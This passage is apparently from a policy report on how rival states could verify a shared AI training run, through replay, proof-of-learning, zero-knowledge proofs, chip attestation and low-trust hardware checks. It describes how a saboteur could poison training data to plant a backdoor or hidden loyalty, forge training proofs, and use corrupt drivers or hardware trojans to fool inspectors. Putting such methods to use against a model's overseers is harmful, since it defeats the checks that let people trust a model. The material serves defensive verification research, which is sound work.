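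Training in live environments is harder to repeat. If the model searches the web, the pages may have changed by the time B replays the run. If a program has ten seconds to pass a test, it may pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow one. If the model talks to a person, nobody can repeat the conversation. A and B could record every reply the model receives from outside and use the recording in the replay. That would show what the model trained on, but not whether the replies were genuine, so A could still plant something on a website it controlled.

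It would be safer to train on frozen copies of websites that both sides have hashed, and to limit programs by the number of operations instead of by time. Small details can still make results differ. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt for one Llama model included the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts produced different answers on different chips, which looked like a hardware problem. A and B, working in different time zones, could have this problem every day.

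### Sabotage or a faulty chip?

Sooner or later the hashes will differ even if both sides are honest, because chips sometimes make mistakes without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says it has become a "critical reliability bottleneck". *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty chips in 35 million chip-hours of monitored training at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

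A run on 1,700 chips for 100 days uses about 4.1 million chip-hours, so at ByteDance's rate, A and B should expect about two such errors. If they train in parallel on two clusters, they should expect about four. An agreement that treated every mismatch as a violation would probably collapse during an honest run.

Faulty chips are hard to catch making errors. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one bad chip, and it went wrong only once. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication that should have given −8.58 × 10²⁰ but occasionally gave a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Some errors appeared only with inputs in a certain range. Standard diagnostic tests find about 70 per cent of faulty chips. However, every error Lei and colleagues detected came from a lasting defect and recurred on the same device, so investigators have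 a pattern to look for.

Suppose A's hash differs from B's at step 312,450. Both sides rerun the step on several other machines. If A's other machines produce B's hash, A's first result was wrong. They then rerun the step thousands of times on the suspect chip. If the error comes back, the chip is probably faulty. If it doesn't, they have learned little, because a real fault may be too rare to reappear.

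Ordinary software faults could also cause a mismatch. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, tested how well three training frameworks handled five newly released models and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. If A and B run exactly the same code, most bugs will affect both in the same way and the hashes will still match. A mismatch is more likely if one side has an older version of some library, or if a restart loaded the wrong saved state. Every machine with the same set-up will then usually repeat the wrong result, and comparing the hashes of the installed programs should reveal the difference. The same comparison would also detect altered code that a saboteur had left in place.

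A saboteur who edited the weights once and then removed every trace would be much harder to identify. Every rerun would give the right answer, just as it would after a rare hardware error. To tell the two apart, A and B could save short fingerprints of intermediate results during each step. A hardware error should begin with one operation on one chip that had correct inputs but a wrong output. An edit made between steps would leave weights that no operation had produced. A single disputed operation is small enough for each side to recompute on an ordinary processor of its choice. But saving the fingerprints would slow the run, and the saboteur might be able to forge the ones saved on his own machines.

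A and B don't have to agree on the cause to continue. They can go back to the last state where they matched and repeat the step, so the wrong result never becomes part of the model. Finding the cause still matters for deterrence, because a saboteur who can always blame a broken chip risks very little by trying. The agreement could require each side to hand over any chip it blames so that both can examine it, and could limit the number of unexplained mismatches. If a cluster is expected to have about two errors in a run, fewer than one honest run in a hundred would have seven or more. This is only a rough guide, since one bad chip can fail repeatedly and ByteDance's rate may not apply to other hardware.

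### Exact copies of the same poison

A perfect replay also reproduces anything harmful in the agreed inputs. If 250 poisoned documents got past both sides' screening, both clusters would learn the same backdoor and all 500,000 hashes would match. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that auditing doesn't remove biases from a model, though it can expose a backdoor that came from undisclosed data. If the replay matches and the hardware is sound, any backdoor must have come from data, code or settings that B has on file, though B may still fail to find it.

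Anyone who checks a training run by replay also ends up with the finished weights. This is not a problem for A and B when they check the shared model, since both own it. But if each later fine-tuned a private version, as Goldstein and Salib propose, neither could let the other check that fine-tuning by replay without giving away the private model. A third country that confirmed the joint run by replay would also get a copy of the shared model.

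## What do cryptographic proofs of training add?

Replay reveals too much when A wants to show B how it fine-tuned a private version, or when a third country, C, wants assurance about the joint run. Replay also rules out secret contributions, such as military manuals that A wants to train the model on but B may not read.

Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning such work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". An alternative is a proof of training, which is statistical or cryptographic evidence that given weights resulted from a stated training process. The statistical methods take fairly little compute, but they are weak and the verifier still has to see data and checkpoints. Cryptographic proofs can hide both, but they are far too slow for a run the size of A and B's.

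### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a method meant to settle who owns a stolen model. The real owner should have a record of the training, while the thief has only the final weights. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and measures how far the result is from the following checkpoint. Because of rounding differences, the verifier can't expect an exact match, so it accepts any distance below a tolerance, δ.

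To save time, the verifier reruns only the parts of training that changed the weights most in each pass through the data. Splicing two training records together to forge a proof leaves a large jump in the weights, whereas honest training usually changes them gradually. The trainer can keep the data private until the verifier asks for particular batches, but then has to reveal those batches.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, described a shortcut. The forger invents a series of checkpoints that lead to the stolen weights, each well within δ of the next. The forger then alters some training examples until training on them hardly moves the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights end up almost where they started, which is close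 enough to the next invented checkpoint to pass.

All seven inventors of proof-of-learning then helped to expose its weaknesses. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that Zhang's attack worked only when the verifier was lax. In one test, the tolerance let a model differ by 10 per cent after 100 steps, and the attack failed when they made the settings ten times stricter. But they also built attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. One exploits the rule for choosing what to check. A forger who knows that the verifier repeats the largest changes can make those few honestly and forge the rest.

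Researchers could block every attack known at the time by making the tolerance depend on the size of each change. But they could not prove that this would stop new attacks, and they concluded that nobody could prove it without a better theory of how networks learn.

A and B can avoid both weaknesses by making training bitwise reproducible and checking randomly drawn segments, but that is just ordinary replay. If they can't reproduce training exactly, the tolerance δ is a bigger problem for B than for the owner of a stolen model, because A only has to change the weights once, by less than δ, while a thief has to forge a whole training history.

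### Testing what the model remembers

The proof-of-training-data methods of Choi and colleagues include a test of memorization. After a model trains on a document, it predicts that document unusually well for a while. If the training log places a document in a certain segment, the verifier can measure the model's loss on it at the checkpoints before and after that segment. The loss should fall by more than it does for similar documents that were not in the segment. Small rounding differences don't affect the test, so the two sides can use different chips.

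This check catches a trainer whose log lists documents the model was never trained on, as most forged training histories do. Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught every known attack on proof-of-learning.

The test is much less useful against a few extra documents. One segment of A and B's run contains about 2 million documents. If A adds 250 poisoned documents to these, every document in the log will still show the expected fall in loss, and B can't test the model's memory of documents B has never seen. If A instead replaces 250 of the listed documents with poisoned ones, one listed document in 8,000 will fail to show the fall, but the signal from a single document is noisy. If the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of the documents that were trained on, it will flag about 20,000 in that segment, and B won't be able to pick out the 250 among them.

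The test also doesn't save much computation. Predicting a document at two checkpoints takes about two-thirds as much computation as training on it, so testing every document would take about two-thirds as much as a full replay.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) consider both these methods suitable for low-value tasks at best. They propose refereed delegation, in which two parties run the same training and a referee with very little computing power settles any disagreement. If at least one of the two is honest, the referee always accepts the right result.

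A toy model with a single weight, w, is enough to see how. Given an input x, it predicts w × x. At each step the trainer subtracts the target from the prediction to get the error, multiplies the error by x to get the gradient, and subtracts half the gradient from w. The four training examples, written as input and target, are (1, 6), (1, 2), (2, 4) and (1, 5). A and B report these weights:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
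|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The final weights differ, so the referee looks for the first disagreement and finds it at step 3. It asks A and B for every operation in that step. Both report a prediction of 3 × 2 = 6 and an error of 6 − 4 = 2, but they disagree on the gradient, 2 × 2, which A reports as 2 and B as 4. The referee does that one multiplication and rules against A, without training anything.

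For the real model, A and B would send hashes instead of numbers. Suppose their hashes match at checkpoint 3,124 and differ at 3,125. Both rerun the 100 steps in between, 1/5,000 of the training, and hash the state after each one. At the first step where the hashes differ, they hash the inputs and outputs of every operation. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the agreed code. If they disagree about an input, each has to use a short chain of hashes to show that its value belongs to the state both had already accepted. The referee recomputes an operation only when they agree on its inputs but not its outputs. Even then, it needs about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model, and it can split a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces.

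This arrangement suits rivals better than the cloud customers it was designed for. A customer must worry that two providers will collude, or that both rent the same faulty data centre, but A and B each have a strong reason to expose the other. They also don't need to agree on a trusted referee, because anyone can repeat a single operation and each side could publish the disputed inputs. The ruling shows who was wrong but not why, so an honest side with a faulty chip would also lose.

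Arun and colleagues' software supported training only on a single chip with 32-bit numbers. With it, training a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67 per cent longer than usual on an Nvidia A100 and 374 per cent longer on an older chip. Their company, Gensyn, has since trained Open-1B reproducibly on 48 chips, so the single-chip limit matters less now.

However, refereed delegation requires both trainers to have all the data, so it can't help with A's secret manuals. It also gives C very little assurance, because C may fear that A and B have worked together to hide a loyalty to both of them in the model. If both are dishonest and report the same weights, the referee has no dispute to settle and accepts a wrong result.

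### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement might be that an agreed program, run on a dataset with a certain Merkle root, produced weights with a certain hash. C could check the proof on a laptop without seeing the documents or the weights.

It may seem odd that anyone can check a calculation without repeating it, but there is a simple trick for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a network. Suppose the prover multiplies two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, W and X, and reports the answer Y. Repeating this takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the verifier picks a column of 1,000 random numbers, r, and checks whether

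Yr = W(Xr),

which takes three million. If Y is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as the prover fixed Y before seeing r and the verifier chose r from a large enough range.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that this check by itself needs access to W and X. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random tests of the same kind on values the prover has committed to but not revealed. For operations that aren't simple sums and products, such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

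Akgül and colleagues describe how to build such a proof for fine-tuning. Before training, the trainer commits to the starting weights, the dataset and a list of settings. It then proves, for each step, that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the loss and gradient follow from the batch and the current weights, and that the optimiser updated the weights and its running averages correctly. Each proof includes hashes of the state before and after the step, so every step must begin from the state where the last one ended, and nobody can edit that state in between.

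A run of 500,000 steps would leave C with 500,000 proofs to check, so the prover combines them. Checking two proofs is a calculation, so the prover can produce one new proof that it checked both and found them valid. Each round of this halves the number of proofs, and after 19 rounds a single proof covers the whole run. Akgül and colleagues combined 10,000 single-step proofs in under nine minutes on four chips. Their final proof was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in less than a fifth of a second.

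### What the fastest systems really prove

Producing the proofs is the slow part, and the published times are easy to misread because they cover different things. Kaizen, a 2024 system, proves full training steps, including the gradient and the update. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen takes 882 seconds per step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that speed, proving 500,000 steps would take 14 years, and the classifier is one ten-thousandth the size of A and B's model.

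The system by Akgül and colleagues, from October 2025, also proves full updates, but only of a LoRA add-on. For the original weights, it confirms only that they haven't changed. At the smaller of the two main settings, each step proof took 16.8 seconds for text 2,048 tokens long, on a server with up to four chips. If each proof covers one such text, A and B's run would need

10¹³ ÷ 2,048 ≈ 4.9 × 10⁹ proofs

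4.9 × 10⁹ × 16.8 seconds ≈ 8.2 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 2,600 years on one server. If each proof covers a whole batch of 64 texts, the batch size they trained with, the figure falls to about 41 years. Once the training is finished, many servers can work on different steps at once, so neither figure is hopeless in itself. But A and B's pre-training changes all 100 billion weights, and nobody can pre-train a model by adjusting a small add-on.

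zkLLMPoT, from October 2026, has the most impressive figure and the most misleading name, since the last three letters stand for "proof of training". For a model with 13 billion parameters, a proof takes 131 seconds. But it covers one forward pass, in which the finished model reads 512 tokens and makes its predictions. It involves no gradient, no optimiser and no training data. Liang and colleagues also did not time a complete proof. They timed the separate operations on one A100, partly by interpolation, and added up the results.

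Even a forward pass over all of A and B's training data would take far too long:

10¹³ ÷ 512 ≈ 1.95 × 10¹⁰ passages

1.95 × 10¹⁰ × 131 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10¹² seconds,

or about 81,000 years on one chip and 48 years on 1,700. That is for a model about an eighth the size of theirs, and it leaves out the learning.

As a rule of thumb that allows for model size, Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work it covers. At that rate, proving the 100-day run would take the same cluster at least a million days, or about 2,700 years. Newer systems are probably more efficient. A forward pass through 13 billion parameters for 512 tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly a tenth of a second on an A100, so the 131-second proof takes only about 1,000 times as long. If the same ratio held for full training steps, proving the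 run would still take about 270 years.

Proofs are more practical for a private fine-tuned version. At 16.8 seconds each, proving 100,000 training examples would take about 19 days on one server, and less on several. A larger model would take longer, and A would have to limit itself to an add-on. But B could then confirm that A's version came from the shared weights by the stated method without seeing the version or the data, which B couldn't do with replay. A can also prove that no more than a certain share of the examples came from a category such as medicine, though B has to trust A's labels.

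zkLLMPoT does let C test the finished model. A and B first commit to the weights, which by Liang and colleagues' figures would take about four hours on one chip for 100 billion parameters. C then chooses some passages or a set of harmful requests, and A and B prove how well the model predicts the passages or how it scores on the requests. Because of the commitment, they can't substitute a better-behaved model after seeing what C chose. The results are evidence for a property claim, but only for the inputs C chose, and they aren't evidence about the training.

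### Sampling, arithmetic and secret numbers

The obvious way to reduce the computation is to prove only part of the work. Lim and Yong split one run of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into 163 pieces, committed to the values passed between them, and proved the first piece, the last and three others chosen at random. This took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. But if one middle piece were false, the chance of picking it would be 3 in 161, or about 2 per cent. Proving only a sample of training steps would have the same problem, as does replaying only a sample of segments. Their system also covers only running a model, not training it, and does not hide any information.

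Proof systems generally work with whole numbers, while AI chips use floating-point numbers and round them. Lim and Yong therefore prove the behaviour of a converted copy of the model. With a smaller Llama-type model, the copy chose the same next token as the original about 85 per cent of the time. They note that a proof about the copy isn't evidence that the original calculation took place. This would be a serious gap for training, because after 500,000 steps the copy's weights would not match the hash of the real ones. To avoid this, A and B would have to train in the proof system's arithmetic. Akgül and colleagues instead accept any update within a small error of the exact one. They enforce this limit at every step, but allowing any error brings back a version of the tolerance that caused so much trouble for proof-of-learning.

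Some systems also depend on public parameters generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers could forge a proof. Lim and Yong generated their parameters on their own machine, which is fine for measuring speed but would not convince anyone else. A and B would have to generate the parameters together, so that neither knew the whole secret. To convince C, they would have to include C as well, because A and B could otherwise pool what they knew and forge a proof.

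Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates proofs of training as still requiring research and development, and counts them among the mechanisms that treaty verification needs most. He describes an alternative from Yonadav Shavit, who also considers zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for this purpose. The two parties would run the checks on a neutral cluster that both trust. In a joint run, part of the shared site could serve as that cluster. A program that both sides have reviewed would replay the steps that use A's secret manuals and report only whether the hashes match. This would roughly double the computation for those steps instead of multiplying it by a thousand or more, but B would have to trust the machines to report accurately, and A would have to trust them not to leak the manuals.

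### A valid proof of a poisoned run

Like a matching replay, a proof would establish only that the stated code, run on the committed data, produced these weights, even if generating the proof took no time or compute. The proof would be just as valid if the documents were poisoned or the code had a hidden flaw. C has never seen the 10 billion documents, and the root is only a fingerprint of them. A valid proof would rule out later tampering with the weights, but C would have to take A and B's word for what the documents contain.

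B can't screen documents that it isn't allowed to read, so secret data also removes B's first defence. A proof could restore some of this protection. A would commit to its secret documents, B would then reveal its screening model, and A would prove that the model had passed each document. Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 53 seconds per 512 tokens for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proofs for a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would take 3.3 years on one A100, or about 17 hours on 1,700 A100s.

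So B could check a modest secret contribution this way, but the check would be only as good as B's screening model. B's staff could not read a sample of the contribution themselves, and B could apply a better screening model later only if A agreed to produce a new proof.

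## Can rivals trust the chips, firmware and drivers they share?

A and B would hash checkpoints, replay steps and run screening models on computers that at least one of them did not make. If A's companies designed a chip, B has to consider that the chip might give a false answer just when B uses it to check A's work. B could insist on chips that both sides trust, or it could assume that none exist, let each side compute on machines it chooses, and compare the results. Comparing results looks more realistic for the next few years, though nobody has built a complete system for it.

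### Beneath the training code

Even if both sides have read and compiled the training program, it depends on other software that one or both of them have never seen. This includes firmware, the small program stored on a chip to start and manage it; drivers, which pass work from the operating system to the chip; and numerical libraries, which contain fast routines for operations such as matrix multiplication.

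| Layer | Nvidia accelerators | Huawei Ascend accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Huawei (China) |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Mainly SMIC (China) |
| Firmware | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Driver | Nvidia, partly open source | Huawei |
| Numerical libraries | Nvidia, mostly closed source | Huawei, partly open source |
| Network between chips | Mostly Nvidia | Huawei |

In each column, one company controls almost everything except the factory. Nvidia's chips also accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so B couldn't replace it with its own. To trust the machine, B has to trust Nvidia and everyone who could infiltrate the company or give it a secret order. A has a smaller version of the same problem, because the factory that makes its chips is in Taiwan.

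### The H20 dispute

China's government raised this worry publicly on 31 July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor safety risks" of its H20 chip (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had developed the H20, an accelerator, to comply with American export restrictions, and Washington had just approved licences to sell it in China. The regulator's reasons, as quoted by TRT World (2025), were that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that unnamed American experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Neither reason is evidence that the H20 contained such a feature.

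Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that the company's chips contain any of these and argued that a secret switch would be a gift to hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Chinese authorities had still urged companies by mid-August to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Inside Nvidia–China Fallout* (2025) reported that a social media account linked to state television called the chips "not safe".

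The restrictions soon extended to a better chip, the H200. Washington eased its licensing policy for the H200 in January 2026, but Chinese customs agents were reportedly under orders to keep it out (HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong in November while Beijing withheld approval, and that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China. Beijing also wants to depend less on American technology, so security may be only part of its motive. Some chips got through, and several Chinese internet companies have about 10,000 H200s each, several times what A and B's run needs.

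None of this reporting shows a backdoor in the H20, but the tracking that the regulator complained about is closer to being put in place. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Nvidia representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that they could do this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced tighter export safeguards (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026)). Certain cloud providers outside the United States will have to run a tool that verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for American government audits (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026)).

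A tool that Nvidia announces openly is not a hidden switch. But B would still be asked to accept a chip from a company that tells A's government where some of its customers keep their chips, and no statement from Nvidia could prove that the chip does nothing else.

### What a bad layer could do to the run

Altered firmware in a network card could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary traffic. B loses little if A receives them, since A owns the model too. A leak matters more if it reaches a third country or a criminal group, or if the leaked data was never meant to be shared, such as the secret manuals that A wants to train on.

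A corrupt driver could also falsify the record. The inspectors' hashes and logs come from the machines being inspected, so a driver that recognised the hashing program could give it a clean copy of the weights while the chips trained a different model. B would then sign the hash of the clean copy.

Altered arithmetic is the most worrying possibility, and its usefulness to a saboteur depends on which layer of the hardware and software is compromised. A few extra transistors on a chip process a stream of numbers, and it is hard to identify from that stream which of the 100 billion weights are involved. A numerical library receives whole matrices, whose sizes and order could reveal which part of the network is being computed.

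To plant a loyalty this way, A could train the necessary changes elsewhere and have the library add them gradually. Changes to 0.1 per cent of the weights would take up 200 megabytes, which is far too much to store in a hidden circuit but might go unnoticed in software packages of several gigabytes. So B should probably worry more about libraries and drivers than about transistors. Software is also easier to change than hardware, and easier to clean up afterwards.

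### Evidence from the laboratory

Hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip, can be extremely small. Chip factories add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each transistor behaves. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed how changing only the dopants could weaken a random number generator based on Intel's design. Its 128-bit outputs would depend on as few as 32 unpredictable bits and still pass standard tests of randomness. The change would not move any wires or transistors, so ordinary images of the chip would look normal.

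This attack would matter when A and B draw their seed. Suppose B generates its secret number and nonce on such a chip and publishes the hash. A could try all 4.3 billion possibilities, find B's number and then choose its own to produce the seed it wants. B can avoid this by rolling an ordinary die instead. About 100 rolls give 256 random bits for the secret number, and another 100 give the nonce.

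*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara et al., 2014) showed that dopant changes can be seen with an electron microscope.

Comparing a finished chip with its design file can reveal more ordinary changes. For *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues photographed four chips under an electron microscope, while a separate team made 40 small changes to the design files. The comparison found 37 of them. The three it missed were all on the most modern chip, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. Nvidia's H100 is made with a newer, nominally 4-nanometre process. The method also finds only changes made at the factory, so it would miss a backdoor that A's designers put in the design file.

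An attacker may not need to alter the hardware. Repeatedly reading one row of memory can disturb the neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used it to flip bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. A single flipped bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80 per cent to under 1 per cent. Error-correcting memory, which A and B's machines would have anyway, repairs single flips. Such a drop in accuracy is also sabotage that both sides would notice quickly, which is very different from a hidden loyalty.

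*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to subversion. The researchers put a trojan in the design of a commercial machine-learning accelerator. When the accelerator ran a network for recognising traffic signs, the trojan replaced a few weights to give it a backdoor. The model file on disk was unchanged, so an audit of it would have found nothing. But the trojan had to be built for one small network that the attacker knew in advance. No published experiment has done this to the training of a large language model, which would be much harder.

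### Asking the machine what it is running

Chip makers do offer a way for a distant customer to check a machine, called attestation. The steps are roughly these:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret signing key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of firmware and software before running it.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old reply.
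4. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes.
5. The customer checks the signature and the maker's certificate, then compares the hashes with the approved ones.

Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption. The processor encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and the customer sends secret data only after attestation succeeds. Nvidia's H100 can do this when paired with a suitable Intel or AMD processor. It seems well suited to the neutral cluster that would replay A's secret training steps.

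In 2025, several academic teams extracted the keys with cheap equipment. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) describes a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between a processor and its memory and records the traffic. Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt that traffic, but they always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same result. The researchers looked for repeats while the processor produced a signature, and used them to work out a secret number in the calculation and, from that, the signing key. Anyone with the key can make an unprotected computer pass attestation. The researchers could also get around Nvidia's confidential computing, which depends on the processor beside it.

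*Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) broke the protection on an older type of memory with a device that cost about $50. Intel and AMD responded to such findings by saying their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks on memory. Careful programming can make keys harder to extract, but the hardware produces the repeated patterns in the encrypted data, so a full fix requires new processors.

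The companies' position is reasonable for a cloud provider that secures its building and doesn't want to steal from its customers. But B's concern is that the building's owner might be the attacker. Guards from both sides could keep such a device out of a shared site, but nobody would stop A from installing one in its own data centre. Even if no one ever extracts a key, B still has to trust the chipmaker, because every step of the check would succeed if Nvidia certified a false key under a secret order from Washington.

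### The case for building a chip both sides trust

Better chips might solve this. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes how rival countries could come to trust such a chip. A FlexHEG chip has a second, simpler processor beside the main one, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out. In a joint run, it could block any program unless both sides had signed it.

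Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial security chips are good enough, because their makers rush them to market and plan for weaker attackers. The rivals could instead design a new chip together and justify every choice to each other. Or each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, with both installed in a device that locks if their outputs differ. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

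Inspectors from every bloc would also watch the factory. They would send chips at random to different testing centres, assign finished devices to customers at random, and image perhaps one chip in a thousand in great detail. At that rate, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of a thousand compromised chips. If a saboteur compromised only the eight chips in one server, the chance would be 0.8 per cent. A and B could do better by ordering 3,400 chips and destroying a random half to inspect them. They would then have a 99.6 per cent chance of inspecting at least one of the eight compromised chips, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering.

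The main obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to spread them widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. He also cites a study that noted there were no working prototypes. He points out that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through one would slow it down. FlexHEG may be worth funding for a later agreement, but a joint run in the next few years would have to do without it.

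### Starting from the assumption that no chip is trusted

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) recommends giving the search for a mutually trusted processor much lower priority. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The working draft treats any chip as suspect unless the party relying on it made and assembled it in its own country. Taken literally, this would rule out the H200 for the American government, because TSMC makes it in Taiwan.

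Each side therefore does its security-critical work on its own small computers, and no result leaves the site until the computers agree. The only parts both sides have to inspect are a few optical ones. A fibre splitter, for example, is two glass fibres fused so that light from one continues into both, and an inspector with a microscope can see that it contains no logic. A data diode lets light through in only one direction. If an inspector has doubts about a part, guards can replace it with a spare and send the original to a laboratory.

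The draft is meant for checking a rival's private data centre. Suppose A has declared that certain servers run only an approved model, and B wants to check one of those servers' answers.

A network tap on the servers' outgoing fibre hashes everything that passes and sends only the hashes to B. B relies on the tap, so A has to check that it isn't leaking secrets. A splitter gives A a copy of the tap's output, and A recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic. The tap could also leak data through the timing or colour of its light, so A converts the light to an electrical signal and back before sending it on. Another splitter returns a copy to B's equipment, which checks that A hasn't changed the hashes.

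Later, B picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice through a data diode into a sealed room inside A's data centre. A must then supply the original data for those hashes. The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Each cluster receives the same copy of the data and checks that it matches the hashes. If A can't produce matching data, it fails the check.

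Each party then has to repeat the calculation on a powerful accelerator, which it may not trust. Its small computer sends the accelerator the model, the question and the settings, but not the answer that A claims to have got. If a corrupt accelerator had that answer, it could return it without doing the calculation. Because it doesn't, it can pass only by arriving at the same result. The small computer compares the two answers itself, which is simple enough for a device with very little code to attack.

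Finally, the parties' computers compare verdicts. If the verdicts match, a short message leaves the room, containing little more than the hashes that B asked about. If they differ, nothing leaves and an investigation begins. B's computer could disagree on purpose to send B one bit of information, so the two sides have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

### Adapting the design to a joint run

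A joint run needs less of this, because both sides may see the shared data and weights. The comparison between independent machines is still useful, and A and B already have it if each trains on its own cluster. A chip or library that alters the arithmetic on one side makes the hashes differ. The commit-and-reveal exchange also hides the expected answer from B's machines until they have finished, as Cankaya's small computer does.

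But two clusters with the same fault will produce matching hashes. If both use Nvidia chips with the same trojan, both will compute the same wrong result without any coordination. Using different brands helps only to the extent that the chips have different origins. CertiSum's exact match was between AMD and Nvidia chips, but both companies are American and have their chips made by TSMC, so a saboteur in Washington or in the factory might be able to tamper with both. The two clusters also shouldn't share a numerical library unless both sides have read all of it.

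The safest pairing would be an American accelerator with a Chinese one, but their results would have to match bit for bit, and nobody has yet shown that they can. Until someone does, B could use ordinary Chinese processors only to settle individual disputes.

Cankaya's random checks would be more useful in A's other data centres, where B is looking for a secret project. By his figures, 3,000 clean checks give 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of the work broke the rules. In the joint run, the checks would probably miss a single altered step, as a sampled replay would.

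Comparing results doesn't protect against leaks, because a chip can compute correctly and still send out a copy of its memory. Protecting against leaks requires physical barriers. Cankaya considers radio signals and power lines the fastest hidden channels, and proposes jamming, shielding and filters. He thinks keeping hidden channels below kilobits per second is much easier than eliminating them.

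Leaking the finished 200-gigabyte model at 1,000 bits a second would take about 50 years. A 2-megabyte manual would take four and a half hours, and a 256-bit encryption key about a quarter of a second. So the weights would be fairly safe, but A's secret manuals would not. If A and B used Cankaya's sealed room to replay the steps that involve the manuals, B's computers would be reading them. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from that room could matter. The room might be as small as three server racks, which makes stricter protection practical.

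### What exists and what remains unbuilt

Many of the parts already exist for other purposes. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices to tap and record its trading traffic in Frankfurt. Researchers have built a switch that removes hidden signals from the timing and headers of network traffic. Another group prototyped a small "sentry", written in 3,543 lines of hardware code, that rechecks a processor's arithmetic before releasing its output. Cankaya has reproduced a 4-billion-parameter model's calculations exactly in software, though his emulator is not yet efficient.

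His list of what is missing is longer. Nobody has built the traffic cleaner as a fixed circuit, which a treaty would probably need so that an attacker couldn't reprogram it. The taps with mutually distrusting processors still need engineering tests and teams that try to break them. It is unclear whether simple splitters work reliably on the fastest links, which matters for training because the traffic between chips is far heavier than a finished model's questions and answers. Drawing the boundary around the whole cluster would avoid this problem, and seems manageable with 1,700 chips but less so with hundreds of thousands. Nobody has yet solved how to power the taps and the sealed room without opening a hidden channel.

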